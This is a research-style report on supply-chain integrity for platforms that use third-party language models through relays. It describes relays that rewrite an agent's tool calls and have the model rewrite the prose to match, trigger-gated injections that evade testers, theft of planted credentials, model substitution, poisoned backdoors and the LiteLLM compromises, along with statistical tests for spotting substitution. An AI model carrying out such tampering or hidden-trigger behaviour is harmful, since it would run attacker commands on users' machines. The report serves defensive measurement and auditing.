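# Supply-chain integrity of third-party language models: what allowlists, logs and human review can and cannot establish

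## What a platform can see when it runs on someone else's model

Many products that answer questions, draft documents or repair code use a language model that another company runs. They send each user's request to the model over the internet, then display or act on the response. The company sells this access through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which programs exchange requests and responses. The product is the *wrapping platform*, or platform, and the company that runs the model is the *provider*. Between the two there is often a *relay*, also called a router, gateway or proxy in the literature, which receives the platform's request, reads it in plaintext (unencrypted) and forwards it to a provider.

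For a platform that runs on someone else's model, supply-chain integrity means that responses come from the model it requested, arrive unaltered and show no behaviour that somebody planted upstream. The platform can inspect very little of this directly. It has the request it sent, the response it received and a bill, but no access to the provider's machines, the relay's machines or the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine the output).

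Platforms use relays to reach many providers with one key, to get lower prices, and to have a fallback when one provider is down. The arrangement is also easy to set up. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. A custom model address made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those let users supply their own credentials or address.

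### One request, there and back

Take a hypothetical code-repair service. A customer uploads a software project whose build fails, and the service returns a patch. It runs no model of its own and reaches a provider through a relay. A single repair goes like this:

1. The platform makes a temporary copy of the project and writes a request. The request contains the name of a model, instructions, the relevant files, some settings and a list of tools the model may use, such as editing a file or running a shell command.
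2. The platform's client library, the package of code that formats and sends API requests, sends it to the address in the platform's configuration. Here that is the relay's address.
3. The relay authenticates the platform, picks one of the accounts it holds with providers, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request.
4. The provider's serving software receives the request, perhaps adds default settings or policy text, and runs the model.
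5. The response travels back to the relay, which records the usage for billing and passes the response on to the platform.
6. The platform's software carries out whatever action the response names, puts the result into a new request and starts again at step 2, until the model returns a final answer.

This account of the relay's role is based on *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which also says that an unmodified client can switch providers by changing only the address.

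The platform's view ends at step 3. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays as paying customers. They point out that a customer can read the response and the account records but usually not what the relay sent upstream. The relay may have forwarded the request word for word, or it may have changed the instructions, picked another model or answered from a cache. The relay also controls the token counts behind the bill and the response field that names the model. Some changes are part of normal service, such as converting between API formats or using a fallback model that the customer accepted, so a difference alone does not prove cheating.

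A request may also pass through several relays in a row. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, retold in the blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), in which a developer buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller buys from an aggregator, which routes requests through OpenRouter, which sends them to the company hosting the model. Every hop has the full plaintext, but the developer configured only the first. Wu and colleagues observe that a wrong response may reveal the problem without revealing which intermediary caused it.

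### Encryption covers each connection, not the path

All of this traffic is encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, the current TLS 1.3 standard, lists three properties of a TLS channel: the client knows which server it has reached, only the endpoints can see the data, and nobody can modify the data on the way without detection. The standard defines an endpoint as the client or the server of one connection.

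When a platform configures a relay's address, the relay is the server. It presents a valid certificate for its own name, and the client library verifies that it has reached the relay. The relay decrypts the request, opens a second TLS connection to the provider and encrypts the request again for that connection. The response returns the same way. Both connections comply with the standard, but TLS establishes only that nobody has changed the response since it left the relay, not what happened before that.

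Luo and colleagues contrast this with the usual man-in-the-middle attack, in which an intruder has to break the cipher, forge a certificate or hijack the route. A relay operator needs to do none of that, because the customer chose to send its traffic through the relay. Encrypting messages all the way from the platform to the provider is not an easy remedy, because the relay could no longer read the fields it needs for routing and would serve little purpose. A signature from the provider would leave messages readable and make changes detectable, but Liu and colleagues found no provider that enforces such a check between model and client.

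The gap exists even when the relay is honest, because a platform receives the same kind of evidence whether its relay is honest or not. Liu and colleagues caught nine of 428 relays inserting malicious code into responses.

### The part a person reads and the part the software executes

Luo and colleagues write a response to the repair service as r = (x, c), where x is the text meant for a reader and c is the field that the software executes. c is usually called a *tool call*, a structured entry that names an action and its arguments. For example, x might be "I will run the test suite to confirm the fix", while c names the shell tool and gives the test command as its argument.

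The platform's software parses the call c and performs exec(c), and the text x has no influence on that step. A relay can therefore replace c with a different call c′ and leave x alone, and the log will show a sentence about running tests beside a command that does something else. A format check does not catch this, because c′ is also a well-formed call to a tool on the allowlist.

On a direct connection, the platform has fairly good indirect evidence that c came from the model, since no third party held the plaintext. Luo and colleagues say the software should perform exec(c) only when auth(c) = 1, meaning that S, the model named in the request, produced c. With a relay on the path, the software still performs exec(c), but nothing has checked whether auth(c) = 1.

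Comparing the text with the action would not reveal a mismatch in the attack that Luo and colleagues built. The relay sends the altered draft back to the same model, using the customer's own key, and has the model rewrite the prose around the fixed malicious field. The text then fits the action and is in the model's own style.

Xie and colleagues stress that the harm from an altered response depends on what the tools can reach. A changed answer in a chat window can mislead a reader, but changing a coding tool's response can do more harm because it contains file edits, shell commands and dependency changes. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that tampering with these affects the repository as well as the text a developer reads. When the tools run on a developer's machine, a tool call runs with the developer's permissions, so one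 altered shell command is enough to take over the machine.

### Four claims that can fail separately

A platform operator who calls the model supply "secure" could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. The repair service shows how each can fail while the others hold. Suppose the service has announced that no tool call can change anything outside the temporary copy of the customer's project.

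The *identity claim* is that the model named in the request is the model that answered. Suppose a provider short of capacity serves a smaller model under the larger one's name, which is a case of *model substitution*. The platform receives the response exactly as the provider produced it, nobody has planted anything in the smaller model, and every action stays inside the copy, but the customer gets worse patches than they paid for.

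Even when the provider serves the right model, a relay can change one argument in a tool call on its way back to the platform. For example, the model might issue a command to run the tests, and the platform might receive one that deletes them. This breaks the *transit claim*, that the response arrived as the provider produced it. Nothing is wrong with the model, and the damage ends when the platform discards the altered response.

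The *behaviour claim* is that the model has no hidden or unwanted behaviour that matters for the use. It fails if someone has planted a *backdoor*, for example by poisoning the training data so that the model leaves out a password check whenever a certain comment appears in the file. Even if the provider serves the model it advertises, the relay passes on every byte and no tool call reaches outside the copy, the customer can still receive a patch without the password check. The announced limit holds, but it covers what tool calls do, not what the patch contains.

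The remaining claim, the *effect claim*, is that a response's consequences stay within a stated limit, whatever the response says. This claim can fail without an attacker. Suppose an engineer at the platform leaves a live database password in the environment where tool calls run. The genuine model makes a routine call to run the tests, which start by emptying whatever database they connect to, and the live data is deleted.

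None of the four claims covers whether conversations stay private. Wu and colleagues note that a relay can store conversations while returning correct answers, and examining the responses would not reveal the storage.

### Containment is a different kind of assurance

Claims about identity, transit and behaviour concern the response and the model behind it, so they need evidence about things upstream of the platform, such as a comparison with the provider's official API, a signature or an examination of the model. The effect claim concerns what the platform's own software does not allow. Controls that support this claim are called *containment*. One example is a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a program cannot touch the rest of the machine. The blog post on Liu and colleagues' work quotes their judgement that sandboxes reduce the damage after execution "but do not authenticate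 where a tool call came from".

Limiting damage and verifying that responses are genuine are separate assurances. A month without damage is weak evidence that the responses were genuine, since a good sandbox would also have contained the harm from tampered ones. Nor does a valid signature limit the harm a response can do. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes a format for signed responses and states that a signature would not prove that the output is true, that the provider added no hidden prompt or that a particular set of weights produced it. Xie and colleagues, whose design stops a relay's operator from reading or altering traffic, assume an honest provider and an honest model, and do not address the case where the model itself emits a malicious tool call.

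Containment works even when nobody knows what caused a harmful action. Software that refuses to delete anything outside the copy will block such a deletion whether it came from a relay, a backdoor or an honest mistake. However, containment covers only the consequences somebody thought to write into the limit.

### Where integrity can fail

*Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen et al., 2024) divides the supply chain of language models into artifacts (data, models, prompts and code), the platforms that host and serve them, the toolchains that build and deploy them, and the applications built on top. Five places in this chain matter most for a platform that buys access through an API.

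| Place | What can go wrong | Claim most at risk | What the platform sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone plants examples that teach the model a hidden reaction | Behaviour | Normal responses until the trigger appears |
| Weights | Someone alters the model file before the provider loads it | Behaviour | Perhaps a shift in the answers, perhaps nothing |
| Serving software | It loads a cheaper model under the advertised name | Identity | Perhaps a change in quality, with no stated cause |
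| Relay | It forwards to another model or edits the response | Identity, transit | A well-formed response over a valid connection |
| Client library | A malicious update changes tool calls after decryption | Transit, effect | Whatever the altered library passes on |

Huang and colleagues classified the literature up to December 2024 and found 218 works on risks to artifacts, but only 11 on platforms and 8 on toolchains. That balance has probably shifted since, because their search predates the 2026 measurements of relays.

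The client library warrants more suspicion than its place at the end of the table suggests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) counts ordinary packages such as OpenAI's SDK among the points of attack, and even a platform that connects directly to its provider depends on such a package. Malicious code in a library runs inside the platform's own software, so it can act without tool calls, using whatever permissions that software has. It can also defeat a signature check that runs alongside it. Xie and colleagues accordingly include the client's verifier among the components that must be correct for their guarantee to hold.

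A team that runs its own relay no longer depends on an outside operator, but it still depends on the relay's software. In March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source relay that many teams host themselves. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the code had access to every request and response on the affected systems. The article attributes the compromise to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one, while the blog post attributes it to a stolen publishing token.

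### A hundred calls in a million

If the hypothetical repair service executes 1,000,000 tool calls a month and somebody upstream tampers with 1 in 10,000 of them, that makes 100 tampered calls a month, or a little over three a day. The rate is an assumption, not an estimate. The nine bad relays in 428 are a share of relays, most of them free ones from public lists, and that share cannot be converted into a share of calls for any particular service.

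A rate per call also understates the effect on customers. If each repair takes 20 calls, a million monthly calls complete 50,000 repairs, and 100 tampered calls in 100 different repairs would affect one repair in 500. A relay operator could also aim all 100 at a single customer without changing the monthly average. In either case, the tampered calls would reach the platform over a valid TLS connection, in the correct format and under the expected model name, as the other 999,900 would.

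## Mapping the path a response takes and choosing whom to route through

A tampered tool call can look exactly like a genuine one, so it helps to know in advance who could tamper with it. A platform can find out by listing every party between its own software and the model. The list does not prove any of the four claims, but it shows whom the platform is trusting for each one, and the platform can remove some of those parties from the path.

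### Drawing up the list

For the hypothetical repair service, an engineer could proceed like this:

1. Find the address the client library really uses. Check the running system rather than the source code, because an environment variable or a company network proxy can override the address written there.
2. Identify the operator of that address and ask which companies it forwards requests to, including the fallbacks it uses when its first choice is down. Repeat the question for each company it names.
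3. For each hop, record what it can read, what it can change, which keys it holds and what it writes to its logs.
4. Beside each entry, note the evidence for it: the engineer's own observation, a supplier's statement or a guess.
5. Date the list, and redo it whenever the supplier, the price or the client software changes.

The second step often stalls after one hop. Lin (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, measured ten relays and notes that such services do not expose their routing or model selection to clients. Even if the cheapest services disclosed their routes, the answer might be alarming. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a resale network of account farms, brokers of false identities and dealers in unused quota. Its proxy servers forward developers' calls through accounts that may not be legitimate. If an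 operator will not name its upstream suppliers, the engineer should record that hop as "unknown" and treat it as hostile.

When the relay uses the platform's own provider account, the provider's usage records offer one partial check, because they show which requests arrived under that account. A request missing from the records was sent elsewhere or never sent. A matching record shows only that some request arrived, and the relay may still have altered the answer on the way back.

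People tend to find more in the third step than they expect. Xie and colleagues point out that a relay holds the tool definitions, tool results and any credentials in the traffic, as well as the prompts. If a test run in the repair service prints a database password, the next request carries that password to every hop.

### Four ways to reach a model

| Route | Who reads the plaintext outside the platform | Who holds the key to the model | What the platform can check |
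|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | The provider | The platform | The provider's own usage records and terms |
| Cloud-hosted endpoint | The cloud company | The platform, as a cloud credential | The cloud company's usage records and contract |
| Self-hosted relay | The provider | The platform's relay | The relay's code, settings and logs |
| Resold access | The reseller and every hop behind it | The reseller, or somebody further up | The first hop's address, responses and bill |

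A direct connection involves the fewest parties, but it leaves the platform without a fallback when the provider is down. Cloud-hosted endpoints such as Amazon Bedrock and Azure OpenAI Service count as relays under Liu and colleagues' broad definition. If the cloud company runs the model on its own machines, it is also the provider in the sense used here, and the identity claim depends on the cloud company's word rather than the developer's. A self-hosted relay gives the platform a fallback without adding an outside operator, but the platform must maintain a program that holds every provider key in one place.

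Resold access is hard to justify for a service that executes tool calls, because the savings would have to outweigh the risk of letting an unknown number of strangers write commands for the platform's machines.

### What 428 resold and free relays did

The best field evidence on resold access comes from a study by Liu and colleagues. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* summarises its full text. Liu's team bought 28 paid relays from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify storefronts and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They registered an account on each relay and ran a coding agent in a sandbox, on tasks that required shell commands, package installs and file edits. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for network connections, changed files and unexpected processes. A separate analysis agent then classified the suspicious executions as benign, potentially malicious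 or confirmed malicious.

A relay counted as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. One of the 28 paid relays and eight of the 400 free ones did this.

The researchers also sent planted credentials through the relays. Some were Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys whose only purpose was to reveal when somebody used them. For 17 of the free relays, somebody used a key that the relay had handled. One free relay emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50. The researchers saw neither behaviour among the paid relays.

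Two of the free relays hid their injections. One injected nothing during the first 50 requests. The other injected code only when the session appeared to run with automatic approval of tool calls and the project was written in Rust or Go. A tester would have found nothing wrong after ten requests to the first relay or a thousand requests to the second about a Python project. Other relays in the sample may have had triggers that the researchers never hit, so the nine found injecting code are a minimum.

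One of the 28 paid relays tampered with tool calls (3.6%, exact 95% interval about 0.1% to 18%), as did eight of the 400 free ones (2%, interval roughly 0.9% to 3.9%). These data cannot show whether paid relays are safer than free ones, and both intervals assume random sampling, which the study did not use. Most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates account for most of the free ones. Liu and colleagues left out enterprise and invitation-only services and did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM. The results show that some relays of this kind tamper with tool calls. A known operator running a large commercial relay would have the same technical access, but the study gives no rate for such relays.

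### Honest relays with bad neighbours

A relay's customers can have their traffic end up with a stranger even if the relay's operator isn't malicious. In one of two experiments on this, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that relay operators use. Other people then ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words, the unit of billing) through the key, and the researchers could see more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They could not always tell whether a relay operator, an unrelated user or a longer chain of relays had picked up the key.

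In the other experiment, they set up deliberately weak relays on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. These decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts. Other people later added the decoys to working relay paths, which sent about two billion tokens of real users' traffic through them and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. Those users had configured a different address and could not see that their requests passed through the researchers' servers.

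In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), the agent ran with tool calls approved automatically. Whoever controlled a decoy could have changed a command in any of these sessions and had it executed without human review, with no need for a hidden trigger. The 91% covers only people whose traffic reached weak relays, so it is not an estimate of the share of all developers who work this way.

### Twenty relays tested by paying customers

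In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays from a more respectable part of the market, publishing the results that November. The relays offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. The researchers found the relays through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches. All had to accept individual customers, and the 13 added after the first batch also had to offer an English interface and payment by card or PayPal. The selection was not random, and the researchers enlarged it after a pilot of low-price services produced results they wanted to follow up.

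The main test used 25 questions per model, chosen because the official model usually answered them correctly and cheaper models usually missed them. It put each question to the relay and to the official API five times and compared the shares of correct answers. If the official API gets h_o of n_o answers right and the relay gets h_r of n_r, the gap is h_o/n_o − h_r/n_r. A statistically significant gap above 20 percentage points was labelled a "confirmed" inconsistency. A smaller significant gap, or a large one of borderline significance, was labelled "suspected", and either label counts as a flag.

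The test flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the other ten. The worst relay answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, against 100% for the official API. However, the difference between the price groups has a p-value of 0.07, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time if price made no difference. A low price is a reason to examine a relay more closely, but it is not a substitute for testing.

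A flag does not prove that a relay substituted the model either. One flagged relay wrapped requests in text apparently meant for a coding client, which could lower scores on general questions even if the relay used the right model. In an early pilot, the official Claude Opus 5 scored 6 out of 40 with the researchers' own instruction to refuse unknown questions, and 20 out of 40 after they removed it.

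The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues simulated cheating by mixing official answers with answers from cheaper models. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the supposed Astra answers, the test raised a flag in only 4% of simulations. When Luna supplied half, the test raised a flag in 78%.

The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the original 36 pairs of relay and model. Nine pairs had a flag both times, 19 had none either time, five lost theirs and two gained one. Some of this movement is probably noise around the threshold. But one relay that charged the official price went from slightly better than official Astra to 25 points worse. In the second round, some of its answers to one question claimed that the 2026 Super Bowl had not yet taken place, while others were correct. The relay may have been sending part of its traffic to an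 older model, but the researchers could not confirm this. A platform that vets relays only at purchase would have missed this change.

#### Tool calls and tokens nobody asked for

In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls although the requests had disabled them, and 24 of those calls came from a single relay. The official APIs returned none, and no relay returned any in the second round. The calls named a harmless dummy tool, and the researchers' client did not execute them. It is unknown whether the relays added the calls or dropped the instruction before passing the requests upstream. Either way, the remedy for a platform is to enforce the restriction in its own software.

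Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. On one short Astra question, the official count was 36 tokens, and three relays reported about 4,417. A long hidden instruction added to every request would produce that pattern, and so would false accounting. Six relays let customers read their balance, and at all six the deductions matched the reported usage at the listed prices to the cent, so checking charges against reported usage would not have revealed a surplus. One of the six, which the study calls R11, was also among the five with large surpluses, so its customers did pay for the extra tokens. At R11's listed rates, including its discount for cached input, the input to the Astra question cost about 17 times what 36 tokens would have cost.

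#### Why no injection turned up

Wu and colleagues also requested code and setup instructions and screened 3,332 relay responses for suspicious packages, commands, web addresses and encoded text. They reviewed every flagged item by hand and confirmed no injections. If the responses were independent, this would put the rate of confirmable injections below 0.09% with 95% confidence. But they were not independent, because each relay supplied many of them. Finding no injections in a hundred responses from one relay is evidence about only that relay.

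This result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' findings, despite the apparent contradiction. Wu and colleagues sent standalone, harmless requests, with no planted credentials or long agent sessions, and executed nothing the relays returned. They sent most relays well over 50 requests, so a simple counter like the one Liu and colleagues found might have reached its limit. But a relay set to act only in auto-approved sessions on Rust projects would not have been triggered. Wu and colleagues also tested only paid services and required an English interface of most of them, whereas free and Chinese-language services dominate Liu and colleagues' sample.

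Even without those differences, the null result would be unsurprising. If one paid relay in 28 injects code, a random sample of 20 has a 48% chance of containing none that do. Neither study refutes the other, and averaging their rates would be a mistake.

### LiteLLM, compromised twice

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and October 2026. These attacks were the year's clearest example of the risk a platform takes on when it hosts its own relay.

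On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to remote machines, then sent them to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the public warning on the project's GitHub page was soon closed as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

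The project's own explanation favours stolen credentials over dependency confusion. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the theft to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its releases. The build did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, so it picked up a compromised one. All build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read the long-lived publishing credentials stored there. The attackers then uploaded packages directly to PyPI without changing the source code. Anyone who compared the package with the public code could have seen the difference, but an ordinary installation does not make that comparison. Customers running the official Docker image (a packaged copy of the relay with everything it needs) were not affected, because that image used fixed versions of its components.

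LiteLLM then separated its build steps, started moving to short-lived credentials and began signing its Docker images. The signatures were meant to let users detect a release published with stolen credentials.

In October the attacker used LiteLLM's release process rather than bypassing it. LiteLLM (2026) states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October. According to the company's early account, reported in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, the attacker had access to three engineers' GitHub accounts. The attacker used one to change the pipeline and start the release, a second to approve it, and a third to delete records of the activity. The release therefore met the requirement for a second person's approval, even though the attacker controlled both accounts. This time the malicious version also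 reached the Docker images, including those labelled "latest" and "main-stable".

LiteLLM at first believed that the attacker had found its engineers' access tokens in the logs of the company's own LiteLLM installation, which was reachable from the internet. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes places a user's GitHub token in the body of a response, and a relay that logs response bodies stores the token too. LiteLLM later warned that parts of its first updates had proved inaccurate or incomplete, so its account of the tokens is less certain than the fact that the pipeline signed the release. In March LiteLLM had also disclosed a separate fault that could write customers' API keys into usage logs.

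The security firm Socket found that the October malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never loaded LiteLLM. Another firm, Wiz, saw the attacker testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after the theft, partly to see whether they gave access to AI models. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of the data stolen in March to 2,488 corporate domains.

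A platform hosting LiteLLM would have installed none of the bad packages or images if it had fixed the exact version of its relay and waited a day before adopting a new one. The October package stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the bad Docker images were up for a little over two and a half hours. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the March packages within five and a half hours. Checking the signature would not have helped in October, because the signature was real.

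Waiting to install updates can also leave a relay exposed to known flaws. In August, LiteLLM fixed a flaw that let any logged-in user of a relay make it send its provider keys to an address the user chose. Every final release before 9 August had that flaw. It is probably sensible to delay routine releases briefly, have a person decide quickly on security fixes, and limit the relay's outgoing connections to the providers it needs.

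### What suppliers put in writing

Many organisations choose a supplier largely on documents, and these are worth reading. OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial terms give customers rights in the output, but do not guarantee its accuracy and leave customers to evaluate it before relying on it. Those terms apply only between the provider and its own customer, so a platform that buys through a reseller may have no contract with the company that runs the model.

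Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, in application since August 2025, requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the market to give documentation to firms that build those models into their own systems. The documentation must let those firms understand what the model can and cannot do. It must cover at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture and size, input and output formats and, where applicable, information about the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. These requirements concern the model as released, and the article does not require a provider to show which model answered a particular request or that the answer arrived unaltered.

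OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, includes supply chains in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. It asks developers to vet suppliers, including their terms and privacy policies, to review them regularly, to keep an inventory of software components and to test third-party models before adopting them. It also recommends verifying model files with signatures and hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents). A platform that uses the model through an API has no file to verify, so it depends on the provider to have checked the files.

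A supplier can sign all of these documents and still send an altered response, so none of them is a technical check. They establish what the platform is entitled to, which matters when a measurement looks odd. If R11's terms disclosed a standing instruction of about 4,200 tokens, the surplus would be an agreed cost. But the bill would show the same figures either way, and the customer still could not confirm that the instruction existed.

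## Testing whether the endpoint serves the model it names

With only contracts and route lists, a platform has to trust the supplier's claim about which model it serves. The platform can test that claim by sending the same prompts to the endpoint (the address under test, whether a relay's or a provider's) and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the answers. The comparison has to be statistical because language models normally pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so even two copies of the same model rarely give identical answers.

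### The hypothesis and the reference

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the named model gives response y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the endpoint. The simplest null hypothesis is that Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt in the test. A test rejects this hypothesis when the observed responses would be unlikely under it. The false-alarm rate is the chance of rejecting an endpoint that does serve the named model, and testers usually aim for 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a substitution.

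That null hypothesis is too narrow, because providers can serve the same model honestly in many ways. They choose a temperature (how much randomness goes into picking tokens), rule out unlikely tokens, penalise repetition and add default instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore test the composite hypothesis that the named model produces the endpoint's responses under some configuration c in a set C of legitimate configurations.

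The platform has to decide what belongs in C. A typical dispute is over quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. The platform should include 8-bit weights in C if it accepts them, but not if it pays for full precision. A larger C causes fewer false alarms but makes a substitute harder to detect.

The choice of reference depends on whether the developer has published the model's weights. If so, the platform can run the model itself, with settings it controls. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, the only available reference is the official API. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division and proposes the official API as the reference for checking resellers and other third parties. A platform that buys a closed model directly from its developer has no independent reference, because the endpoint it needs to test is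 the official API. It can compare this month's answers with last month's, but a match would not show that the named model answered in either month.

### Comparing samples of text

The most general method compares whole completions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proceed like this:

1. Choose the prompts. Their simulations used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
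2. Collect about ten completions per prompt from the reference and ten from the endpoint, each up to 50 tokens long.
3. For each pair of completions y and y′ of the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same token: k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}.
4. Add the average similarity within the reference sample to the average within the endpoint sample, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two samples. The result estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
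5. Work out how large the MMD would get by chance, either by drawing fresh pairs of samples from the reference or by shuffling the labels "reference" and "endpoint". Reject the hypothesis if the observed value is in the top 5%.

If the endpoint and the reference serve the same distribution, the endpoint's completions resemble the reference's as closely as the reference's resemble each other, and the MMD is near zero. The test needs only text, so an official API can be the reference. With ten completions per prompt, its median power against quantised and watermarked models was 77.4%. It detected every complete replacement by a different model except within the Llama family, where power was about 75% for close relatives. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints for less than $1 each and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

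Bruckner (2026) shortens the completion to a single word in *One Token Is Enough*, asking for a random number, colour or city. Models are bad at choosing randomly. When asked 30 times for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. The test uses ten such tasks in four languages, for a total of 40 prompts. For each prompt, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the endpoint's answers and the named model's, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. It rejects the endpoint if the average divergence is above a threshold.

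With all 40 prompts, the false-alarm and miss rates are both 7.3% at the threshold where they are equal. With 16 prompts and 15 answers to each, or 240 queries, the equal rate is 9.5%, and the test costs a few cents at most. These error rates are acceptable for a cheap first screen but too high to support an accusation. If one endpoint in 20 substituted its model and both error rates were 7.3%, about 60% of the flagged endpoints would be serving the model they named. The method also excludes models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off, including those behind some flagship endpoints, because their answers are no longer direct samples.

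### Scoring responses with the model's own weights

A platform that holds the weights can learn more from a single response, because it can compute how likely the genuine model was to write each token. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 prompts to the endpoint once and generate 100 responses to each prompt from a local copy of the model. They score a response by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks among the model's predictions, where rank 1 is the most likely next token.

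For prompt i, the statistic rᵢ is the share of local responses that score below the endpoint's response, with ties broken at random. If the endpoint runs the same model, rᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With the n values sorted as r₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ r₍ₙ₎, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly they are spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

The test rejects the endpoint when ω² is larger than chance would explain at the 5% level. Zhu and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It detects hidden jailbreaking instructions well but has more trouble detecting quantisation. Its power was 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions of three small models and 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions, averaged over shares of substituted traffic from 0 to 100%.

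API-TAIL, which dates from October 2026, was built for the composite hypothesis and for endpoints that substitute only some of their answers. Legitimate settings tend to shift a whole batch of responses, whereas a substitute adds individual responses that look odd. The procedure has four steps:

1. Send 200 ordinary prompts to the endpoint and score each response with the local weights. At token t, let s be the surprisal (minus the log of the token's probability), H its expected value and σ² its variance. The response's score is z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²), so typical text scores near 0 and text the model would hardly write scores high.
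2. Recompute the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keep the one that brings the sum of all z scores closest to zero. This absorbs most of the shift from honest settings.
3. Count the responses that still score above 3.
4. Compare the count with a threshold. To set it, the auditor simulates honest audits under each of 16 to 19 configurations, finds the 95th percentile of the count for each and takes the largest.

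Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest based on documentation and a short probe. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at every endpoint. When a substitute wrote 10% of the responses, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and response length. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

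In the remaining three combinations, the endpoint served the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, in place of Qwen3.8-27B. On short responses, power was 33% or 42%, depending on who hosted the older model. On long responses from the developer's own platform, power was zero, and doubling the budget to 400 requests did not raise it. A relay that keeps serving the previous release without disclosing it, as one of those tested by Wu and colleagues may have done, could pass this audit repeatedly.

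Mei and colleagues also recalibrated the tests from Gao's and Zhu's teams to tolerate every configuration in the same honest set. This left neither test with any power to detect 10% substitution on short responses. Mei's team had developed a competing method, and its main comparison gave Gao's test only two responses per prompt. But a separate check with ten responses per prompt also found no power, even at 25% substitution.

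### Questions and tools that separate models

Choosing better prompts can help as much as better statistics, especially for closed models, whose weights outsiders can't use for scoring. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts at the edge of what the model knows. Every good model knows the common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. A model answers some questions between these extremes the same way each time, sometimes wrongly, while other models often answer them differently. A repeatable mistake is as useful as a right answer because the test measures agreement with the reference.

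The auditor first asks the official API to propose obscure numerical facts, then asks about each one again under varied settings and keeps the questions whose answers stay the same. The auditor puts these questions to the official API again to measure how often its answers differ from the recorded ones, and sets p₀ to the 99% upper confidence bound on that rate. The auditor then asks the relay the same questions and counts k mismatches among n valid answers. The audit flags the relay if Pr(X ≥ k) is below 5%, where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀.

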